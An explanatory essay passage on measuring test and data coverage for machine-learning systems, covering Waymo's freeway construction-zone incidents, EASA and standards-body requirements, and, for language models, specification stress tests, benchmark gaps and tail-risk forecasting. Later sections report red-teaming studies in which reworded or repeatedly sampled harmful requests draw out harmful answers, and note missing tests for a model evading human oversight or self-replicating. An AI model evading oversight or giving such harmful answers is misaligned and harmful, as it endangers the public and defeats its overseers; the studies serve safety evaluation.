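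At this rate, a car that meets 100 scenes an hour would encounter a new category every two and a half hours. Engineers can't tell from this estimate what the new scenes will be like or whether the car will handle them well. The estimate also depends on how finely they divide the scenes. The share of scenes that count as new can range from none, if the only category is "driving", to all of them, if every scene is its own category.

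Pal and colleagues extend the idea to situations that are rare in the data but not absent. Their *blind-spot mass* is the probability of meeting a situation with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They applied it to wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking, and to 275 hospital admissions. With a threshold of five examples, the blind-spot mass was about 95% for the hospital data, and also for the sensor data when situations were finely divided.

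These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Although Pal and colleagues present the measure as a Good–Turing estimate, they calculated the results from ordinary frequencies, which give unseen situations a probability of zero. The 95% is therefore the share of existing records that belong to thinly covered situations. The figures also depend heavily on how situations are defined. In one public sensor dataset, adding sensor tilt and movement intensity to the definition raised the number of situations from 14 to 78 with the same data. The dataset's 1,533 records came from only two people, and neighbouring records overlapped in time, so they were far from independent.

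*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applies a related calculation to driving. It uses the *coupon collector's problem*, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to collect at least one of every kind of coupon. Here, the coupons are categories of motorway scenario, which a neural network learns from recordings. The researchers add an imaginary category, choose its probability, and simulate how many scenarios a dataset needs before it contains every category, including the imaginary one.

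An unlisted category with probability p is missing from n scenarios with probability (1 − p)^n. This is the same formula as for failures, so 3/p scenarios are enough for a 95% chance of recording the category at least once. A category that makes up 0.1% of scenarios takes about 3,000. Recording every category takes more scenarios. For 95% confidence, it takes about 750 with 100 equally common categories and about 9,900 with 1,000. Finer categories describe traffic better but need more data, a trade-off that Roßberg and colleagues examine.

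Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, this calculation doesn't show how common unlisted scenarios are, because engineers have to assume a probability for them. The network also assigns each scenario to the closest category, so it would put a new kind of scenario in an existing category unless engineers set a maximum distance.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% lower, or about 841 fewer crashes. The human figure includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police, which makes Waymo look better, but crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% less frequent without that correction.

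This is strong evidence about the average risk on the streets where the cars drove. But Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because the cars have not driven enough miles on them. It also combines many software versions. Waymo explains that separating them would leave too little data for each, and it evaluates each new release by other methods.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, according to Waymo's report to the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. Freeway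 trips resumed from 25 June.

Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three Waymo cars entered another active closure on 5 November, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it suspended driverless freeway trips in other states too. Its taxis kept operating on city streets, where federal data show a falling crash rate per mile, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo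 from driving on freeways* (2026).

The injury figures and the ban are compatible. An average over millions of miles weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a serious fault in a rare situation barely changes the average. To show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one freeway closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with closures without a mistake, and miles on open roads wouldn't count towards that number.

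The incidents were also clustered, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three at one closure in November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so a fleet of thousands provides fewer independent tests than its mileage suggests.

Waymo had certainly listed freeway construction, an obvious condition, by the time of the November incidents. But a single entry for "construction zone" covers closed ramps, gaps between cones and closures near another hazard, and a system can handle some of these well and still fail on others.

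### Detecting unfamiliar inputs in use

If engineers can't test every situation in advance, they can add a detector that warns when an input lies outside the domain. The car could then slow down or ask a person for help. Pal and colleagues describe several common methods. One flags an input if the network's highest class probability is low. Another flags an input if the network's internal outputs are too far from those for the training data.

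The two-neuron braking network shows how a confidence check and a check against the training data can each fail. The network's confidence is the difference between its two outputs, which grows with distance from the switching point at 26 metres. At 300 metres, far outside the domain of 0 to 100, the difference is 274, larger than for any input inside the domain. A confidence check would therefore accept this input, but a check against the training data would flag it. At 28 metres, where the network should brake but doesn't, the difference is only 2, so a confidence check could flag the input. A check against the training data would accept it, because it is just 3 metres from a training example.

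Pal and colleagues similarly argue that a detector may flag very few inputs as unfamiliar even though the network has little data for many of the rare but valid situations it encounters. Detectors also disagree with one another, as Dola and colleagues found when they compared three filters.

False alarms are also a problem because unfamiliar inputs are usually rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 lies outside the domain, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of ordinary inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are real. A car that stopped at every warning would be unusable, but a less sensitive detector would miss more unfamiliar inputs.

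The new software in Waymo's June remedy was supposed to recognise freeway construction zones better and slow down whenever it detected that it might be in one. The November incidents show that the remedy was not enough, but the published accounts don't establish whether detection failed again or the cars recognised the closure and responded wrongly.

Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can come close to the best possible detector in every case if it learns only from examples inside the domain. The difficulty is easiest to see when inputs inside and outside the domain can look alike.

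Suppose a detector receives one number, the visibility in metres, and its training data are spread evenly from 50 to 150. In one case, all the outside inputs are between 0 and 50, so the best detector flags everything below 50 and makes no mistakes. In another, a dirty lens makes all the outside inputs read between 50 and 100. If missed outside inputs and false alarms count equally, the best detector in this case flags everything below 100. It catches every outside input but also flags half of the ordinary ones, for an average error of 25%.

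The training data are identical in both worlds, so a learning method can't use them to determine which detector is best. If the learned detector flags nothing from 50 to 100, its average error in the second world is 50%, twice the minimum. If it flags everything in that range, its average error in the first world is 25%, while the minimum there is zero. For any compromise, the average error is at least 12.5 percentage points above the minimum in one of the two worlds, however many training examples the method has.

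The theorem doesn't rule out good detectors when engineers know something about the outside inputs. Fang and colleagues also identify cases where learning is possible. Engineers could, for example, collect images from dirty lenses and train the detector to recognise them. But this only helps with problems that someone has thought of, so the detector also depends on a list of conditions.

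## What evidence do regulators ask for?

Regulators have to decide whether to approve systems that nobody can test on every input. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the most explicit account of the evidence regulators expect in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The non-binding paper lists objectives and "anticipated means of compliance", the methods EASA expects to accept, so that companies can prepare for certification before formal rules exist.

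### EASA's demands on data

A company needs separate datasets for training the network, comparing versions of it during training, and running the final tests. Objective DM-07 requires the company to verify these datasets, which includes reviewing their completeness against the requirements and the operational design domain (ODD).

As an example, EASA suggests dividing the domain into hypercubes, which are multidimensional bins like those in the VerticalCAS study, and counting the data points in each. EASA leaves the number of divisions to "the granularity required" for each parameter and gives no minimum number of points. The number of divisions can determine how complete the data appear. Suppose 10,000 points are spread evenly over two parameters. With ten divisions per parameter, there are 100 bins with about 100 points each. With 1,000 divisions per parameter, there are a million bins,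 and the same data occupy at most 1% of them.

Another suggestion is to use principal component analysis to plot the data in two or three dimensions and look for clusters and empty areas. This is quick, but reducing the number of dimensions can hide a gap. For example, points that form a hollow sphere look like a filled disc in a two-dimensional plot.

EASA acknowledges that engineers rarely have reliable information about how often things happen in the ODD. It concludes that they must assess completeness case by case, with several methods, and that this usually takes "extensive expert work and expert judgement".

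DM-07 separately requires the company to show that its data are representative, meaning that they are independent samples from the right distribution. For simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness, the company can use standard statistical tests. EASA thinks such quantities may not describe images well enough, because nobody can list every background. It therefore also describes a discriminator, a function that estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the domain. The discriminator must give a high probability for data from inside the domain and a low one for data from outside, so the result depends on which outside data the company tries.

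Even the standard statistical tests can be hard to use. Stefani and colleagues describe an earlier trial by EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace on a network that predicts how long a part will last. The trial compared the durations of different flight phases with bell curves specified in the operational design domain (ODD). The tests could reject data that visibly matched the curve, and their results changed with the significance level.

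Completeness and representativeness also conflict. If a condition occurs on one flight in 100,000, a representative dataset needs about a million flights to contain ten examples. Adding ten examples to a smaller dataset makes it more complete but less representative. Stefani and colleagues suggest checking representativeness first, then completeness, and repeating both checks whenever new data change the mix. O'Brien and colleagues' method avoids some of this conflict because it tests each cell separately and then weights the results by use.

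DM-07 also covers the correctness of the data, but not of the network's outputs. EASA lists problems such as wrong labels, cameras that differ between development and service, and mistakes in removing outliers. Mistakes in removing outliers can also make a dataset incomplete, since a rare but valid input may look like an outlier.

### Does the test set cover the whole domain?

Objective DM-08 is a final check on the ODD and all the data. The company has to reassess the ODD, because every earlier count depends on it. The company also has to confirm that the test set covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but EASA doesn't define the necessary level.

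Christensen and colleagues propose a way to derive the ODD from recorded data, since experts often leave something out. They place a smooth bump on each recorded point, so that each point gives any other condition x an affinity αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1. They combine these into

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

and count x as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. If two points give x affinities of 0.5 and 0.4, for example, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, x is inside, although neither point would be enough alone. Engineers set the threshold with recorded data that they kept aside for the purpose.

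Comparing the ODD derived from the data with the experts' version could reveal conditions that the experts forgot. But using the derived ODD to judge whether the same data are complete would be circular. If nobody recorded snow, the derived ODD will exclude snow, and its absence from the dataset won't appear as a gap.

Objective LM-16 calls for an evaluation of the trained network's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". Stefani and colleagues read this as pairwise coverage, which counts pairs of parameter values. The literal wording refers only to pairs of parameters, which are far fewer.

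Either reading requires much less data than filling the hypercubes. Four parameters with ten divisions each give 10,000 hypercubes, but a hundred well-chosen points can cover every pair of divisions and leave 99% of the hypercubes empty. A company could therefore meet the pairs criterion with data that look very incomplete by EASA's hypercube suggestion.

Other objectives concern correctness more directly. The company has to test the network against every requirement and provide a numerical generalisation bound. EASA accepts that these bounds are often too loose for large networks and allows bounds based on a large test set instead. It considers formal proof promising for robustness but so far limited to local checks.

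The requirements for training data are weaker when a company buys a ready-made network. Only the test set has to pass the data checks, and the supplier's documentation can count as evidence about training. This is practical because the buyer may never see the training data, but it makes the assessment rely more on the test set.

### What MLEAP found

EASA was counting on a research project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) to supply better methods. According to EASA, Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funded the two-year project, and EASA managed it. The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. In MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP final report* (2024), they describe three uses of machine learning in aviation:

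| Use | Data | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions | Speech with several accents | 10% of words wrong |
| Finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft | Images | 95% accuracy |
| Avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft | Precomputed lookup tables for choosing advice | Fit the lookup tables completely |

The consortium identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness. It grouped them into technical requirements that shape the ODD, steps in the development process, and other aspects of data quality. It reviewed more than 80 publications and tools, then tried the most suitable methods on small datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on the three aviation tasks.

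No method isolated even a subset of the factors, although ideally a method would isolate them one at a time. Engineers therefore can't tell from a poor score whether the ODD is badly written, the collection process missed something or the data have some other fault. The MLEAP Consortium calls the information from these methods "fuzzy" and says it needs rigorous expert analysis.

The methods produced results for tables and images. For speech, the consortium analysed embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent recordings, and got nothing useful. One project's experience with a few methods doesn't prove that nobody can measure the completeness of speech data. But engineers need such methods least for collision avoidance, which has the clearest list of parameters of the three tasks.

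The consortium still found the overall results encouraging and dismissed few methods. It recommends starting from the ODD to decide which data to collect, then using the trained network's behaviour to improve the dataset. The second step can reveal conditions the network handles badly, but only if somebody has tested them. EASA had expected the project to provide further means of compliance and criteria for using them. The consortium produced a table for selecting methods, which it describes as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

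### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for formal rules on AI. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls the requirements technology-independent. A rule that has to suit both a speech recogniser and a collision-avoidance system can't easily specify a fixed number of data points.

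AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the comment period had closed, but EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal. That proposal is to move towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to systems that operate without a person present and to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. Such a network may have no fixed training dataset to divide into hypercubes, so engineers would have to determine which situations occurred during training.

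In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA suggested questions for regulators to ask companies, including whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they selected and labelled their data and made sure the data were representative. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. For example, a software tool may not need approval if someone independently checks everything it produces.

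### An industry standard still in draft

Companies usually show that they meet aviation rules by following industry standards. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards organisations, the European EUROCAE and the American SAE International, has been working on a standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Kaakai, who wrote about the take-off system limited to Mach 0.4, co-chairs the European group.

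The standard is late. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026 and was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's web page for the group, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

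The presentation describes a process in which companies set requirements for performance and data quality, with stricter objectives where a failure would do more harm. It gives no coverage measure or minimum score. Once in service, a network counts as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". But SAE International and EUROCAE also equate safety with meeting agreed performance thresholds, so a "correct" network can still make mistakes. For example, Pai's airport sign detector could miss one image in ten and still meet its requirement.

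The standard's first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. Aviation assurance levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety, and the standard excludes A and B. On large aircraft, the usual limit for a level C failure is about one in 100,000 flight hours, compared with one in a billion for level A. By the formula for clean test runs, supporting the level C figure takes 300,000 independent hours without a failure. A hundred machines could complete those hours in about four months, but would need 3,400 years for level A. Excluding levels A and B therefore restricts the standard to functions for which testing can provide meaningful evidence.

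### The AI Act and the road-vehicle standards

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Companies must also identify gaps in their data and decide how to address them.

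"To the best extent possible" makes completeness depend partly on effort. If two companies' datasets have the same gap and only one company could have filled it, that company may be in breach while the other complies, even though their networks would be equally untested there. Judging completeness against a "purpose" is also looser than judging it against an ODD, as EASA does, because a purpose such as "screen job applicants" doesn't list operating parameters.

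The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for uses like recruitment and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, as part of a programme to reduce regulatory burdens. Article 10 doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, but the EU has to take it into account when it writes rules for those industries, as EASA did in NPA 2025-07.

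Carmakers rely on voluntary international standards. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, like the missing goal in Uber's path prediction. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign the system to handle the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company chooses an acceptance criterion and derives a target from it, such as a number of test hours. Even after meeting the target, the company can't count the hazardous scenarios that nobody has found.

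ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It asks companies to derive requirements for their datasets from the vehicle's safety requirements, considering properties such as completeness and representativeness, and to support the result with a structured safety argument. This ties the data more closely to particular hazards than EASA's hypercubes do. Like EASA's guidance, it leaves companies to decide how much data is enough.

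### Which demands can an auditor measure?

Most of these demands combine something an auditor can count with a choice that the company has to defend:

| Demand | What an auditor can measure | What the company has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| EASA: complete data | Points in each hypercube | The parameters, the divisions and the minimum count |
| EASA: representative data | Difference from a target distribution | The target and the largest acceptable difference |
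| EASA: separate test data | Data points shared with the training set | That near copies don't matter |
| EASA: all pairs of parameters | Share of pairs covered | Which values to distinguish |
| EASA: generalisation bound | The bound itself | That it is low enough and its assumptions hold |
| AI Act: complete data | Nothing as written | What was possible, and what the purpose requires |
| ISO 21448: acceptable remaining risk | Failures in a number of test hours | The acceptable rate, and that tests resemble use |

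Only the demand for separate test data comes with a pass criterion, which is that the test set must share no data points with the other sets. This criterion is easy to meet without achieving its aim. Two successive frames of a video are different data points, so one could go into the training set and the other into the test set. The network would then be tested on an image almost identical to one it had learned from.

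Companies might fill such gaps with thresholds like those Stefani and colleagues use for representativeness. The researchers say explicitly that these thresholds are engineering guidance, not regulatory limits. EASA could accept them or ask for something stricter.

### Should approval depend on judgement?

The best reason to rely on experts is that nobody has found a score that could replace them. A fixed pass mark for coverage would reward companies for choosing wide bins, and a high score would still be weak evidence of how the network behaves inside each bin. No count would have revealed that Mach 0.4 is too low for heavy cargo aircraft, because the mistake was in the ODD, and spotting it takes someone who knows how those aircraft fly. Expert judgement also lets a regulator demand less evidence for a maintenance aid than for a system that steers an aircraft.

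But experts overlook things too, as Uber's did when they left jaywalkers out of the path prediction. Two regulators might also judge the same evidence differently, and a company that is refused approval can't easily tell how much more data it needed. The company has usually chosen the parameters, bins and target distribution itself, and it has a financial interest in the result.

Regulators could estimate how many important conditions have been missed by having two teams list them independently. Suppose one team finds 40 and the other 30, with 24 in common. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80%. If it found the same share of all conditions, there are about 50 in total. The teams found 46 between them, so about four are missing from both lists. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things, which is likely if they have similar training. A high estimate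 would still be a good reason to delay approval.

Setting the pass mark for completeness in advance would also help. EASA already advises companies to set requirements for their representativeness methods first, so that they don't justify a choice after seeing the results. Under the same rule for completeness, a company would have to commit to its parameters, divisions and minimum counts before measuring coverage, and an independent expert could challenge them then. The choice would still be a matter of judgement, but the company could no longer widen the divisions afterwards to raise its score.

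## What would coverage mean for a language model?

EASA's checks on data start from an operational design domain (ODD), but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have one, because its users can type anything. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100 = 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Most of them are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^400 made sense, 10^100 would remain.

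The task is also open-ended. A request for a birthday poem has many good answers, so testers can't simply compare the output with a label. They need a judge who accepts any good answer and rejects the rest. Chatbots also usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Correctness on a single input is then a probability, and testing a prompt once gives only one sample.

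### Behaviour documents as specifications

The closest thing to a specification is the document in which a company describes how its models should behave. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The Model Spec is a long text in ordinary prose, with worked examples. Each section has one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. If rules from different levels conflict, the higher-level rule takes precedence.

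Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presents its document as finished or universal. Anthropic notes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August update of the Model Spec clarified how a model should handle questions with false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. People often ask chatbots questions with false premises, so even common inputs can lack clear rules.

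### The stress test of October 2025

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems by comparing a dozen models' answers to difficult requests. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write, for each pair, a request that forces a choice between the two. In one example, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs.

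They also produced two versions of each request in which the user clearly favours one of the values. After removing refusals and unfinished texts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios. Five models from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 then answered them.

To compare the answers, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Opus write a scale for each value in each scenario, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes the value to 6 for one that strongly favours it. They placed every answer on both scales. The disagreement in a scenario is

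D = the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores

For example, if six models score 0 on a value and six score 6, D is 3, the maximum. Zhang and colleagues counted a D of 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. In a varied subset of about 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

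They then checked the answers of the five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the only detailed document of this kind that was public at the time. Three models from different companies acted as judges and decided by majority vote. An answer failed if they found that it broke the rules or that its compliance was unclear. Each column covers 1,000 scenarios:

| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
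|---|---|---|---|
| All five models pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

All five failed in 0.7% of the scenarios with the lowest disagreement and in 9.7% of those with the highest. Zhang and colleagues see such shared failures as a sign that the document itself is at fault, and some of their examples support this. For example, the Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to withhold dangerous information. If a request could serve either research or harm, and the document doesn't list that danger, both helping and refusing break a rule.

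Other examples show incompleteness instead of contradiction. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. The judges passed all of these answers, so the document didn't distinguish a helpful refusal from an unhelpful one.

The numbers are weaker evidence against the Model Spec than the examples are. In 95% of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, at least one of the five gave an answer that the judges accepted, so the Model Spec usually permits some answer. Failures shared by all five models are more common when disagreement is high, but partly because failures in general are more common there. Among scenarios with at least one failure, all five models failed in 4.6% of the random sample and 6.2% of the high-disagreement sample, a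 difference that could be due to chance. High disagreement therefore mainly indicates that at least one model has broken the rules.

The judges often disagreed as well. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet failed 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One dispute concerned a science curriculum for a parent who wanted to leave out evolution and climate change. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because of what it omitted. The Model Spec calls for factual accuracy, and the judges disagreed about whether an accurate answer also has to be complete.

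The scenarios came from random pairs of values, not from real use, so the percentages don't show how often users run into these problems. The most dangerous requests are also underrepresented, because the models that wrote the scenarios often refused to produce them.

### Checking the text itself

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that disagreement among models is an indirect signal of contradictions in a specification. Models may also disagree because their training or abilities differ, and nobody outside the company that trained them knows which version of the specification shaped which model. If all the models resolve a contradiction the same way, comparing them won't reveal it.

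Xie and colleagues therefore examined the Model Spec directly. They divided it into 405 rules and recorded when each applies and what behaviour it requires. Checking every pair would have meant more than 80,000 comparisons, so they sorted rules of equal authority into 32 groups by topic. A language model then searched each group for pairs of rules that contradict each other. To report a pair, it had to describe a situation in which both rules apply, and show that no answer satisfies both and that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict.

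The model reported 13 contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five of them by hand. In one, a user submits code with a syntax error and asks the model to add comments and return only the code. One rule forbids changing parts of a text the user didn't ask to change, while another requires code to run without syntax errors. Fixing the error would break the first rule, and leaving it would break the second. But the rule about running code includes the word "typically", so OpenAI could argue it already allows for this exception. The company responded positively to all five reports and began internal discussions.

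Five contradictions among 405 rules is a small number, but it is a minimum, because the method misses conflicts between rules in different groups and sets of three rules that conflict only when all three apply. It also cannot find missing rules, since it starts from the rules that are there, so it tests the document's consistency but not its completeness.

### What do benchmarks leave out?

Language models have no list of operating parameters, so researchers have to adopt or construct one before they can measure what a test set covers. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used the US government's catalogue of occupations to study 43 benchmarks for *agents*, models that carry out tasks in several steps, for example in a web browser. They had a language model match the benchmark tasks to areas of work and to skills, and human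 annotators agreed with about 90% of the matches in a sample. An area or skill counts as covered if at least one task matches it.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Areas of work covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| SWE-bench (fixing software) | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

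GDPval covers far more than WebShop with a fiftieth as many tasks, so a test set's size is a poor guide to its coverage. In total, the examples match 13 of the catalogue's 23 job families and 35 of its 41 skills. These categories are very broad. Legal work counts as covered with only 0.3% of the examples, and management with only 1.4%. Most examples involve computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check.

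Another approach takes the list from inside a model. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) used a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each labelled with the concept it seems to respond to. They measured how strongly each concept was active while the model processed a benchmark, relative to the average concept. This method covers every concept found with the autoencoder, whereas RACC uses only directions related to harmful prompts.

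For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 314 concepts were missing from all ten benchmarks in the main test. They included explaining why the assistant needs more information and explaining its limitations. Concepts about keeping professional boundaries in role play had some of the lowest scores. In a separate analysis, Bohacek and colleagues found little about compilers or computer security in SWE-bench, which makes sense because none of its twelve software projects is a compiler or a security tool.

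The method can't find a gap if the model has no concept for what is missing, much as an autoencoder trained without snow can't reveal that the tests lack snow. Many of the gaps it does find don't matter. A language model classified only 5% to 35% of Llama's concepts as relevant, depending on the benchmark, so a person still has to decide which missing concepts belong in the test.

Gaps can be most serious when a benchmark is meant to provide evidence of safety. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or do AI research. More tests are available now. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks, with one group for loss of control.

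Even a question on the right topic may not measure the intended ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that only about half of the accompanying papers discussed whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and that nearly all had a weakness in at least one area.

### Combinations of skills

A model can handle each skill separately and still fail when a prompt requires several at once. *Skill-Mix* (2023) tests this by choosing a few skills at random, such as using a metaphor, along with a topic, such as gardening. The model must then write a short text that combines them. With 1,000 skills, there are about 41 billion ways to choose four and 8 trillion ways to choose five, even before choosing a topic.

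A few hundred random combinations are enough to estimate how often the model succeeds on average, but they cover almost none of the possibilities. Covering every pair of skills is more manageable. There are 499,500 pairs, and a prompt with five skills covers ten of them, so it takes at least 49,950 prompts. Testers could treat a prompt's other features, such as language, length and tone, the same way. As with weather and road surfaces, though, covering pairs only helps if prompts with the same features tend to succeed or fail together.

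Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, provide evidence that a model's probability of giving a harmful answer often differs between prompts with the same meaning. They had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance when the request was reworded with the same meaning. Passing a test on one prompt may therefore be little evidence that a model would pass on even the closest paraphrases.

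### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Testers can use the variation between prompts to forecast failures that haven't occurred yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the *elicitation probability* p of each test prompt, the probability that the model's answer to it shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A prompt can have a measurable p even if the model has never misbehaved in response to it, because the model's own token probabilities show how likely it was to produce a given harmful sentence. They convert p into a score:

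ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher p gives a higher score. The forecast relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of prompts that score above ψ follows a simple rule when ψ is high:

log(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

This is a straight line, so Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The share is 1/n for the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, which gives

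ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper has −b in place of +b, a sign error.)

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then raises the expected highest score by 0.5, so for 100,000 prompts it would be about −0.5. In terms of probability, the worst of the 1,000 test prompts produces the unwanted behaviour about 1% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 would produce it about 19% of the time.

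Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

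Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and searched them for keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

The method assumes that the prompts a model receives in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when attackers adapt their prompts to the model or users find new applications. A forecast based on ten scores also depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test.

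### Rare answers to a single prompt

Estimating p for full answers takes many samples when p is small. Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests to five small models 10,000 times. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. At a million queries a day, a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million would occur once a day on average.

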